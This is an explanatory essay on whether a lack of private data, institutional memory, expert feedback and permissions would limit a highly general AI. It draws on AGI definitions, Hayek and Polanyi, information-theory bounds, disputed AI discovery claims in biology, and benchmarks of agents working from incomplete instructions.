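# How far would lack of proprietary data, institutional memory, expert feedback and permissions limit a highly general AI?

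## What is the difference between being able to do a task and having access to what it needs?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Such a system could do, or learn to do, almost any desk job if it had the necessary information and tools, but it might not have them. A company's customer files are private, much of what long-serving staff know was never written down, some kinds of work need an expert to judge their quality, and nobody may sign a contract for a firm without authority. Economists, AI researchers and AI companies disagree about how far these things would hold a very general AI back. Some think they would limit it for a long time, however clever it became, while others think a capable enough system would work out, ask for, buy or be given whatever it lacked. They disagree partly because they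 treat three questions as one: whether the limit exists in principle, whether it restricts AI today, and whether it would last.

Consider a brilliant analyst on her first morning at a firm that supplies medical equipment. She knows accounting and contract law, writes well and learns fast. Her manager asks her to renew the contract of a hospital group, the firm's largest customer, and to set the new price. She has no accounts, no files, no colleague to ask and no authority to sign. She has every skill the task takes, and she cannot do it today. Four kinds of access are missing:

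- Proprietary data is recorded information that its holder keeps from the public. The analyst needs the hospital group's order history and the firm's own costs.
- Institutional memory is what an organisation knows about its own past decisions, exceptions and ways of working, on paper or in people's heads. Three years ago the firm delivered a batch of faulty pumps, and the sales director promised the hospitals a price freeze over the phone.
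- Expert feedback is the judgement of a qualified person on whether a piece of work is right or good. The analyst needs somebody who has negotiated such contracts to read her draft and tell her where it is weak.
- Permission is the authority, and the technical means, to read a system, change it, spend money or bind the organisation. She needs a login, and somebody has to let her sign.

Any one of these can be missing while the rest are present. If she lacks only the order history, she will write a sensible letter but guess the price. If nobody mentions the phone call, she will confidently raise the price and break a promise she didn't know about. Missing feedback causes harm more slowly, because the contract goes out, nothing visibly goes wrong, and she repeats the same weak clause in the next forty. Without permission, she may have the right letter ready by noon but be unable to send it.

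These categories overlap somewhat. A login is a permission that also gives access to data, and a written note of the price freeze would be both data and memory. The remedies still differ, because an administrator can create a login in a minute but can't create a record of a phone call that nobody wrote down.

Skill and access are different, but firms routinely give access to people who have skill. Most new hires get proprietary data, institutional memory, expert feedback and permissions within months, often without asking, by sitting near people who have them. The example of a new hire therefore supports less than it first seems to.

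### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument that access is separate from capability goes like this:

1. Generality is a capacity to learn and to reason.
2. Many valuable tasks depend on particular facts and rights that other people hold.
3. The capacity to learn and reason does not include those facts and rights.
4. So capability alone does not deliver the result of those tasks.

The conclusion that capability is not sufficient is weak, and therefore hard to reject. A fire needs oxygen, but oxygen seldom determines whether a house burns down, because it is rarely scarce. Access can be a bottleneck (the input that limits the result, so that more of the others adds little) only if it is scarce as well as necessary, and the premises don't show that it is scarce. Somebody who expects AGI to change work quickly can accept all four lines and still argue that the limit would be temporary,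 because owners would open their files once the system was good enough to make that worthwhile.

A bolder optimist disputes premise 3, at least for facts, arguing that a strong enough reasoner might reconstruct much of a company's position from public evidence, although inference has its own limits. The same objection seems hopeless for rights, because even if the analyst predicts perfectly that the director would approve her letter, she still doesn't have the director's approval.

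Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and the disagreement is over the word "many". A proof in number theory requires no customer records. Much programming work comes with the materials it needs, and software tests can take the place of expert feedback. The more someone thinks valuable work resembles contract renewal rather than mathematics, the more weight they will give to access.

Some people also dispute Premise 1, though it looks like a harmless definition. If AGI means a system that gets the work done, then generality already includes whatever access the work requires. And if intelligence is largely accumulated knowledge, there may be no underlying ability that can be separated from knowing the facts.

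### What definitions of AGI measure

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that does at least as well as a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and 100 per cent means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

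The test items either draw on knowledge that most educated people share or include the material they require. In one reading question, the model has to find a battery's warranty period in a document it is given. An arithmetic question gives the number of pens Janet has and the number she buys. The model does not have to find out who keeps the warranty documents or get permission to open them. The definition therefore assumes access, and a system with a full score would be in the analyst's position on her first morning. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this. They say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, they leave out specialised know-how of economic value, and they do not offer the score as a direct predictor of automation.

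The test of long-term memory storage comes closest to testing access. Its items include formatting a balance sheet to match a standard that the user discussed earlier in the week, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the usual workarounds, very long prompts and searches through stored documents, do not replace a lasting memory for private dealings and only hide its absence. But the test measures whether a system keeps what it has heard. A model without such memory would need to be told about the price freeze again every morning, and even one with perfect memory would need to be told once.

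*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, finds that the ten-ability definition leaves out autonomous agency and does not specify whether performance under prompting is enough. If it is, a system could meet the definition while still relying on a person to choose the task and provide the papers.

Forecasts can rest on the same assumption. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) go through the areas in which GPT-5 lost marks and judge how hard each will be to fix. All of these areas are capabilities, such as visual reasoning, avoiding hallucination and speed. They judge that only continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment, needs a real breakthrough. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives a 50 per cent chance that a public model will score above 95 per cent by the end of 2028. He and Hiscott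 liken general intelligence to an engine that turns inputs into outputs. His estimate covers what a model will be able to do, but not whether it will have access to the inputs it needs.

OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Those humans have logins, colleagues and signing powers. On a strict reading, the system must outperform them at the work as firms actually organise it. Access is then part of the definition, and companies could delay AGI by refusing to connect their systems, without any change to the model. On a looser reading, humans and AI are compared on equal terms, with the same files, and the charter assumes access much as Hendrycks and colleagues do. OpenAI does not specify which it means. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the company's new principles put less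 emphasis on AGI than the 2018 charter did.

Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft have treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. No system could earn that without customers, contracts and bank accounts, so this definition requires access to them. They object that a product such as the iPhone can earn billions with no general intelligence.

The argument about access only makes sense if AGI is defined by capability, as in the ten-ability definition. If AGI must by definition do most of the economy's work, a system without the access to do that work is not yet AGI, so lack of access delays AGI rather than limiting it. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and its surroundings and still disagree about whether it is already AGI and only lacks access.

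### Hayek, Polanyi and the 2008 debate

The second premise is much older than AI. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) argued against central planning on the grounds that planners treat the relevant facts as if one mind could have them all. He thought a panel of well-chosen experts might have the scientific knowledge, but not the knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples are a shipper who makes a living by using the spare space on half-empty steamers, an estate agent who knows of temporary opportunities, and a manager who knows that a machine is standing idle. He also remarks on how much people in any occupation have to learn after their theoretical training, which is the analyst's situation.

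Hayek also argues that others can use a person's local knowledge only if they leave the decision to that person or get their active cooperation. This bears on permission because it means the person has a right to withhold what they know.

Only part of Hayek's argument applies to AI. He held that local knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. That is less of an obstacle for a system that can read the orders and e-mails themselves, but the need for cooperation is as great as before. Hayek also gives an argument for the other side. When tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know why, because the higher price is enough to make them economise. Prices give outsiders a useful summary of what insiders know, and an AI can read them as well as anyone, but some knowledge, such as the promise to the hospitals,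 has no market price.

Hayek's shipper could describe his half-empty steamer if he chose to, but some knowledge cannot be put into words. The philosopher Polanyi (1966) began *The tacit dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, a short introduction to his thought, gives hunches and informed guesses as examples. A sales director may sense that a customer is about to leave and be unable to explain how she knows, so she could not pass on everything she knows even if she cooperated fully. This supports premise 3 less than it first appears to, because people do pick up tacit knowledge by practice and by watching others. A system that learns from examples might do the same if it had the examples, so the obstacle may be missing data rather than a barrier in principle. AI may even make some tacit knowledge easier to pass on.

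The doubt about premise 1 goes back to late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same volume, Hanson thought a core question was how much of a mind's power comes from its architecture (its general method) and how much from its content (what it has accumulated).

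Hanson leaned towards content. One of his cases was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what computer tools would look like, and his skilled team used its own tools to build better ones. Yet the team never came close to displacing anybody, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a big community of builders and users.

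Yudkowsky put more weight on method. He answered that Hanson's view required not only that minds need content, but also that there be no master trick for learning or producing it. Years later he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that ignored centuries of human writing about the board game Go and played better as a result. A comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the two men's predictions, drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the AI systems then causing excitement relied heavily on imitating human experts and that game-playing programs were the exception.

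Go is a poor guide to the analyst's problem. AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules and could see who had won each game, so it could generate its own training data by playing itself. Self-play could not have revealed a fact like the phone call about faulty pumps. Even if Yudkowsky is right about a master trick for learning, premise 3 still holds for facts of that kind, because the trick needs something to learn from. Hanson's small insights are mostly shared know-how, and a model absorbs much of it by training on public text. Neither man was mainly arguing about private records or the right to sign, so deciding their 2008 debate would not have settled the question of access.

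### OpenAI's Frontier platform

OpenAI (2026) made a version of the argument to its customers when it launched Frontier on 5 February 2026. Large companies use the platform to build and manage agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions with tools. OpenAI wrote that the way companies build and run agents is slowing them down, and that the obstacle "isn't model intelligence". It said agents need what people need at work: shared context, onboarding, hands-on learning with feedback, and clear permissions and boundaries.

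OpenAI says it began work on Frontier by looking at how firms take on people, and Frontier's features closely match the analyst's four gaps. It connects data warehouses, customer records and ticketing tools. Its onboarding covers institutional knowledge and internal language. Agents get feedback so that they learn "what good looks like", and each has its own identity with explicit permissions.

There is reason to doubt OpenAI's diagnosis, because the company was selling the remedy and also sells the models, which gives it a motive to find the fault elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* describes the launch as a move against Anthropic and Google, which many observers considered stronger with business customers. The launch text also offers little evidence. In one case, engineers had been spending about four hours tracing the cause of each failed hardware test, and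 agents with access to the simulation logs, internal documents and code cut that to a few minutes. OpenAI gives no figure for the same model without those files, or for a weaker model with them, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from access. OpenAI also concedes that part of the gap exists because customers' teams are still learning how to get agents past the pilot stage, and it sends its own engineers to help them.

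The launch also supports the optimists, because some large owners of private data were willing to connect an outside company's agents to their systems. HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first adopters. The launch text has no details on how much access these companies gave the agents, or what they let the agents do without asking.

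## What can no amount of reasoning supply?

A system that cannot open a company's files can still try to infer their contents from public evidence, but information theory limits how well it can do this. The evidence contains a fixed amount of information about what is in the files, and thinking about it for longer cannot increase that amount. This limit applies to every possible reasoner, including one far cleverer than any person, so it is the strongest support for the argument that access matters.

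### The data processing inequality

Entropy measures how uncertain somebody is about a fact, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, which a single yes-or-no answer removes. Four equally likely possibilities have two bits of entropy, eight have three, and a random six-digit code has about 20. Entropy is lower when some possibilities are more likely than others, because the answer is easier to guess. For a fact X whose possible values have probabilities p, the formula is H(X) = −Σ p log2 p. Evidence Y usually reduces the uncertainty, and H(X|Y) is the average amount that remains after seeing Y. The reduction, H(X) − H(X|Y), is the information that the evidence contains about the fact, written I(X;Y).

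Let X be the contract that a customer's buyer would accept, and let Y be all the evidence a system has. The system thinks about Y and produces an answer, Z. If Z depends on X only through Y, the answer cannot contain more information about X than the evidence did:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

This is the data processing inequality. To prove it, we can count the information that Y and Z together contain about X in two ways. If we start with Y, the total is I(X;Y), because the system made Z from Y alone and so Z adds nothing. If we start with Z, the total is I(X;Z) plus whatever Y adds, which cannot be less than zero. The two totals are equal, so I(X;Z) cannot be larger than I(X;Y).

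The proof holds however the system gets from Y to Z, whether it takes a second or a year, runs its own software, or consults a million copies of itself. The copies may catch each other's mistakes, but if they all have the same evidence, they can't add any information about what the buyer wants beyond what that evidence contains.

Y must include all the evidence the system has ever received. For a language model, that means its training text, the user's request and any attached files. Outsiders seldom know all of this evidence, so they can easily mistake an answer the model found in it for one it reasoned out from very little.

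Most reasoners infer much less than their evidence supports. A detective, for example, can work out more about what happened in a room than a passer-by who sees the same things. Some failures that seem to come from missing information may therefore come from a lack of skill, and a more capable model may learn more from the public record than any analyst has so far.

### Fano's inequality and the price of a guess

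Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, turns the remaining uncertainty into a minimum rate of error:

H(X|Y) ≤ h(P) + P log2(M−1)

M is the number of possibilities, and P is the chance that the guess is wrong. h(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P, which is at most one bit. To see why the inequality holds, suppose somebody who knows the answer has to correct the guesser. She first tells him whether he was right, which takes at most h(P) bits on average. If he was wrong, which happens a fraction P of the time, she also tells him which of the other M−1 possibilities is true, which takes at most log2(M−1) bits. Her corrections remove all his uncertainty, so his uncertainty can't have been greater than the average number of bits she needed.

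Suppose the hospital group in the medical-equipment example will accept exactly one of four contract terms, and only its buyer knows which. If public evidence leaves all four equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. The smallest P that satisfies the inequality is then 0.75, since h(0.75) + 0.75 × log2(3) is 0.81 + 1.19, or 2. Any guesser, however intelligent, is therefore wrong at least 75 per cent of the time. If public evidence narrows the uncertainty to 1 bit, the minimum error rate falls to about 19 per cent.

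How much this matters depends on the stakes. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the person making it learns a fact first. Suppose the right term is worth $100,000 to the firm and a wrong one is worth nothing.

| What the evidence leaves | Uncertainty | Error of the best guess | Expected income | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four terms, equally likely | 2 bits | 75% | $25,000 | $75,000 |
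| Two terms, equally likely | 1 bit | 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| One term at about 81%, the others at about 6% each | 1 bit | 19% | $81,000 | $19,000 |
| One term, for certain | 0 bits | 0% | $100,000 | $0 |

The two middle rows have the same entropy but very different odds. Fano's inequality gives only the lowest error that a given amount of uncertainty allows, and the actual error may be much higher.

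The 81 per cent row also shows how much skill and access are each worth. An analyst who ignores the public evidence and guesses at random earns $25,000 on average. One who uses it perfectly earns $81,000, so good reasoning is worth $56,000 to the firm. The remaining $19,000 depends on information that only the buyer can supply.

Mistakes usually cause losses, which makes the missing fact more valuable. If a wrong offer loses the firm $50,000, a guess among four equally likely terms has an expected loss of $12,500, so a firm that doesn't know the term does best to make no offer. Knowing the term is then worth the full $100,000. But if the firm would send its standard contract whatever the buyer wanted, the fact is worth nothing, because it would not change the decision.

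### What the bound does not cover

The bound holds for fixed evidence, but an agent can gather more by asking questions, searching or running experiments. With four equally likely terms, one honest answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 25 to 50 per cent, and a second raises it to 100 per cent. The first answer is worth $25,000 and the second another $50,000. A rejected offer also provides useful evidence if the buyer allows a second one. A more capable agent may choose better questions, but the buyer does not have to answer them.

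Many private facts also leave public traces. A hospital group may publish its budget, invite tenders for similar equipment or advertise for a new purchasing manager, and any of these could change how likely each of the four terms is. Other facts leave hardly any public trace, such as the sales director's promise. Somebody with the firm's invoices might infer it from three years of unchanged prices, but the invoices are private too.

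Other tasks don't depend on a private fact. The rules of Go determine the result of perfect play, so in Shannon's sense a player who knows the rules has no uncertainty about the best move. The difficulty is all in computing it, as it is with a proof in number theory. Even some secrets are like this. In widely used forms of encryption, the public key determines the private key, which stays secret because deriving it would take a huge amount of computing.

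How often the bound matters depends on how much uncertainty public evidence leaves in real tasks, and someone has to measure that uncertainty. Two recent episodes in biology show how hard it is to judge from outside.

### Google's Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies stretches of DNA that sit inside bacteria and spread by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's head carries its DNA, and its tail gets that DNA into a bacterium, but a given tail works only on certain bacteria. Some of the elements Penadés studies, called cf-PICIs, make heads but no tails. It was unclear how they still spread across different bacteria, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* Penadés's group found that the heads join up with the tails of many different phages. The group withheld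 the result because a patent was pending, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025).

In 2024 Penadés gave the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several language models propose, debate and revise hypotheses. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, with his group's own first, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*. Penadés was so surprised that he e-mailed Google to ask whether it had access to his research. Google replied that it did not, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. The paper on the system, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, which Google DeepMind (2026) published in *Nature* in May, presents the hypothesis as one that Co-Scientist reached independently with "only minimal background information".

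Horizons reports that the short background given to Co-Scientist included the research question, the introduction and the reference list of Tiago Dias da Costa, who worked on the study with Penadés. The material also contained the group's 2023 paper on how this family of elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature", so the theft of tails was already public. In 2023 the group believed that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. It had since found, but not published, that they can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has said that everything was already in print, "but in different bits".

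Earlier papers thus contained most of the answer, and one step remained. That step may have been easy for Co-Scientist because it overlooked the same-cell restriction, which had held the human researchers back. In that case, the insiders' extra knowledge included a mistaken belief that an outsider was better off without. The reference list may also have helped. If da Costa compiled it after the group had its answer, his choice of papers narrowed the search, and that choice counts as part of Y.

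The *Live Science* headline contrasting ten years with two days is misleading for a similar reason, because the group's earlier work produced some of the papers that Co-Scientist started from. Those papers could not confirm the system's answer. It had five candidates, and it took the group's experiments to show that the top one was right.

A good guess can still be valuable. Google DeepMind claims that an early hint would have saved Penadés's team years, and da Costa says in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that he hopes such systems will rule out dead ends. But one success doesn't show how often the top-ranked hypothesis is correct. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised that an AI had made new knowledge from existing information,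 but considered Google's study more of a showcase.

### Anthropic's enzymes and the Copenhagen group

Nobody seriously disputes what the system had to work with in the Co-Scientist case, but people did dispute what Claude had to work with after an announcement on 23 September 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with finding a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

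The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA, and they occur in very large phages called jumbo phages. A partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats sit beside the gene for the enzyme. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new reverse transcriptase systems. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to review. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, one agent noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find,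 the agent worked out how many copies of the pattern there were and checked both known systems and published papers for anything similar.

If that account is complete, the DNA data already contained the answer, and Claude made better use of the evidence than most biologists had. Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, gave a different account to the New York Times, in a report that appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He said he had come across the same enzymes in 2022, and he and his colleagues, who called them jumbotrons, had studied them for four years without publishing. Over the past three years they had also used Claude for code, drafts and administrative tasks, and Mestre had shared with it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about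 jumbotrons. The reporters reviewed his Slack messages, figures and conversations with Claude, which seemed to show that Claude had been extensively involved in his research.

Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", and that its biologists had no access to them. Previous studies had already identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic credited Claude only with recognising the repeats and the additional protein, a narrower claim than some headlines suggested. Mestre replied that his group had recognised both more than a year earlier.

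The most worrying possibility for other users is that the drafts became training data. Mestre raised it but has no proof. He later told CNN (republished by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*) that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* also finds no established evidence that Anthropic used it. Anthropic's denial is specific, but outsiders would struggle to check it without seeing the training data.

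Mestre now thinks it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Some of the circumstances are consistent with this view. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that he and many others knew about these systems. In 2023, a company Mestre had advised filed a patent covering the enzymes he found, and patent applications usually become public after 18 months. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and have not described their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. But nobody has shown that any of them knew of jumbotrons, and Anthropic maintains that its researchers only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory work,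 according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

The best evidence for Anthropic's version is in its preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, which suggests that people with the right data could have made such finds. Mestre doubts that the agents could have succeeded so quickly, because jumbotrons are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence.

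Mestre was also struck that Claude had turned to the same 2022 experiment on infected bacteria that his group had analysed. This is weak evidence that Claude drew on his drafts, since two groups with the same question and the same published data could easily choose the same experiment. The DNA was also in the database that the agents searched, so elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* overstates the case when it presents his private drafts as the only way the information could have reached the model. Publishing the prompts would help show whether the drafts played a part. So would repeating the search with a model that Anthropic trained before Mestre shared them, although an older model would also be weaker.

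On present evidence, Claude is at least as likely to have inferred its answer from the DNA as to have obtained it through a leak, and the amount of human guidance is uncertain. The inequality cannot be used to distinguish these explanations, because Claude would have had enough evidence for its answer under each.

The search also reached a point where more reasoning about the database did not help. Anthropic does not know what the system does, and Constantin reports that the team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active. Human scientists had to run laboratory tests to learn whether cells turn the repeats into separate RNAs. Mestre told elDiarioAR that the enzymes are retrons, a type of reverse transcriptase that makes DNA from an RNA template, and that they are nothing like CRISPR. If he is right, his group knew something important that the agents did not find. If his drafts explained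 the function, this counts slightly against the idea that the model had absorbed them.

Mestre is moving his projects from Claude to open-source models and has urged other scientists to think carefully before using proprietary ones. Finkelstein expects many to hesitate to enter unpublished results into such tools.

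## How much worse do capable models do when information is missing?

Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate when the uncertainty of a fact is known, but it doesn't show how uncertain the facts in real tasks are. Researchers have measured the effect of missing information by giving a model a task with complete instructions, then again with something left out, and comparing the scores. In recent experiments, the losses range from about 6 percentage points to more than 50. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers chose the tasks and what to leave out.

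In all of these experiments, the missing information was part of the user's instructions, and the agents kept their tools and permissions. The results therefore apply mostly to institutional memory and unstated expectations, less to private records, and not at all to signing authority.

### Deleting part of a request

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, found the largest losses. They work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests for AI models, and they took their tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests whether an agent can choose and use the right software tools. SWE-Bench Pro asks it to repair faults in real programs, and TheAgentCompany puts it to work in a simulated software firm, with jobs in finance, human resources and data analysis. A language model split each request into separate pieces of information, of four kinds:

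- The goal is what the agent should produce, such as a spreadsheet of each employee's earnings.
- A constraint is a rule or limit on how to do it, such as the budget for a flight.
- An input is the source to work from, such as a particular file or database.
- Context is background that the agent needs to understand the request, such as jargon, business rules and conventions.

Pu and colleagues then deleted one or two pieces from each request. One original request was to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates, and put them in a spreadsheet. The shortened version leaves out the calculation but still names the two files and specifies a column headed "Total Earnings", so a careful agent could work out what to do. Another request specified a particular sky blue for header cells. The shortened version mentions only a new background colour, so the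 agent can't work out the shade by reasoning.

The finished set has 285 shortened requests, which Pu and colleagues call variants. In some runs the agent could put questions to a simulated user, a language model that knew the original request and what was missing from it. The simulated user answered questions about the deleted parts and told the agent to use its own judgement on everything else. Here are some of the scores, which give the percentage of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts:

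| Benchmark | Model | Full request | Part missing | Part missing, agent could ask | Trials in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |
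| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% | 48% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |

On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 lost 53 points when information was missing and recovered 31 of them by asking questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 ended slightly above its starting score of 88 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the starting score comes from 75 original tasks and the later figures from 100 variants of them. Asking helped least on TheAgentCompany, the benchmark most like office work. Its 85 variants were made from only 13 tasks, and the models often failed to finish those tasks even with full instructions.

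### Why the fall is partly built in

The scores on MCP-Atlas are 100 per cent because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts. This filter is reasonable, since removing information can't lower a model's score on a task it already fails. But it also excludes tasks that models fail for lack of skill, so missing information looks like a bigger share of the problem than it would in a random sample of work.

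They chose the missing parts in a similar way. The language model rated each piece of information for how badly a wrong value would damage the result and how easily an agent could guess it, and gave priority to pieces that were important and hard to guess. The team then ran agents on the variants and classified each variant as outcome-critical if every attempt failed, benign if every attempt succeeded, and divergent if some succeeded and some failed. They discarded any variant in which the deletion had only created a different task that the agents could complete. For MCP-Atlas, they started with 666 variants and selected 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign ones.

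The headline figure depends largely on this mix. When it wasn't given the missing parts, Opus 4.5 solved 14 per cent of the outcome-critical variants, 73 per cent of the divergent ones and 90 per cent of the benign ones, or 47 per cent overall. With 20 outcome-critical and 50 benign variants, the same success rates would average about 70 per cent.

GPT-5.2's fall to 69 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro may come almost entirely from how the team sorted the variants. The model solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all of the other 69, as the definitions would require if the team had used GPT-5.2's own trials to sort them. If so, 69 per cent is just the proportion of easier variants that the team chose to include. Sonnet 4.5 solved 45 per cent of the same outcome-critical variants without asking anybody, so many of them could be solved without the missing information. Some of GPT-5.2's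 recovery to 91 per cent may also be luck, because a model that fails a task three times will sometimes succeed on later attempts.

Pu and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether agents notice gaps and ask about them, which requires plenty of gaps that matter. The design suits that purpose, but it makes the fall in performance a poor estimate of how much worse agents would do when information is missing in ordinary use.

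### What people leave out in practice

A better estimate starts from what users actually leave out. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests that software developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 problems from SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, two widely used tests built from public reports about open-source programs. In 88 per cent of the real requests, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link or a date. The same was true of 7 per cent of the benchmark problems. When developers wanted a bug fixed, they explained what the program should do instead in 5 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent in the benchmarks.

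Kim and colleagues then shortened 381 benchmark problems to match real requests, without changing the task or its correct solution, and ran seven models three times on each version. All seven did worse on the shortened versions, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest, fell from 53.9 to 45.9 per cent, and MiniMax M3, the weakest, from 34.1 to 30.1 per cent. Scores fell more on requests to fix bugs than on requests for new features, by an average of 9.1 and 3.7 points respectively.

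These losses are much smaller than those on MCP-Atlas, and they are probably a better guide to everyday coding, because Kim and colleagues didn't pick tasks because models could solve them or delete details because models failed without them. However, they used only problems whose descriptions covered every kind of information they wanted to vary, and these were somewhat harder than the ones they excluded.

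The true drop in performance could still be smaller, because the agents in this test couldn't ask anything, whereas a developer can answer questions and correct a mistake in the next message. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) is one attempt to include that conversation. It turns 75 fully specified coding tasks into sessions in which a simulated user with a set personality introduces the work. Some developers also get help with their instructions. Kim and colleagues began with the first recorded requests from 1,589 sessions and set aside 523, about a third, because they were plans written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Such plans may well contain more detail than a developer would type.

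The true drop in performance could also be larger. The benchmark problems come from well-known public projects, so a model's training data may have included the original report, or even the fix. The model could then fill in details that the shortened request leaves out. It would not have this advantage with a company's private code.

### Facts an agent can find for itself

Some details mattered far more than others. Kim and colleagues tested four of the models, removing information from the bug reports one step at a time. Removing miscellaneous details, the description of the software environment and the instructions for reproducing the fault lowered scores by only 1.8 points altogether, and none of these removals caused a statistically significant loss. Removing the sentence about what the program should do lowered scores by a further 8.0 points. Casual wording had no consistent effect when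 the information stayed the same.

This is probably because an agent can get some of the missing information elsewhere. It can look up the software version on its machine, and it can often reproduce a fault by running the program. But the code may not show what the user wants to happen instead. The models searched a little harder when requests were short, taking 1.8 per cent more steps on average, but this didn't make up the difference.

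A request for a new feature already includes what the program should do, and the most useful extra detail was the reason for wanting the feature. Removing that reason lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but only one of the four models had a drop large enough to rule out chance.

The oddest result in Pu and colleagues' data may also have arisen because the agent could find the missing facts elsewhere. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 still solved 91.7 per cent of the variants that lacked context, compared with 42.3 per cent of those missing part of the goal, 40.8 per cent of those missing an input and 36.7 per cent of those missing a constraint. Being able to ask made no difference to its score on the context variants. Context includes business rules and unwritten conventions, so at face value this counts against the idea that institutional memory matters much.

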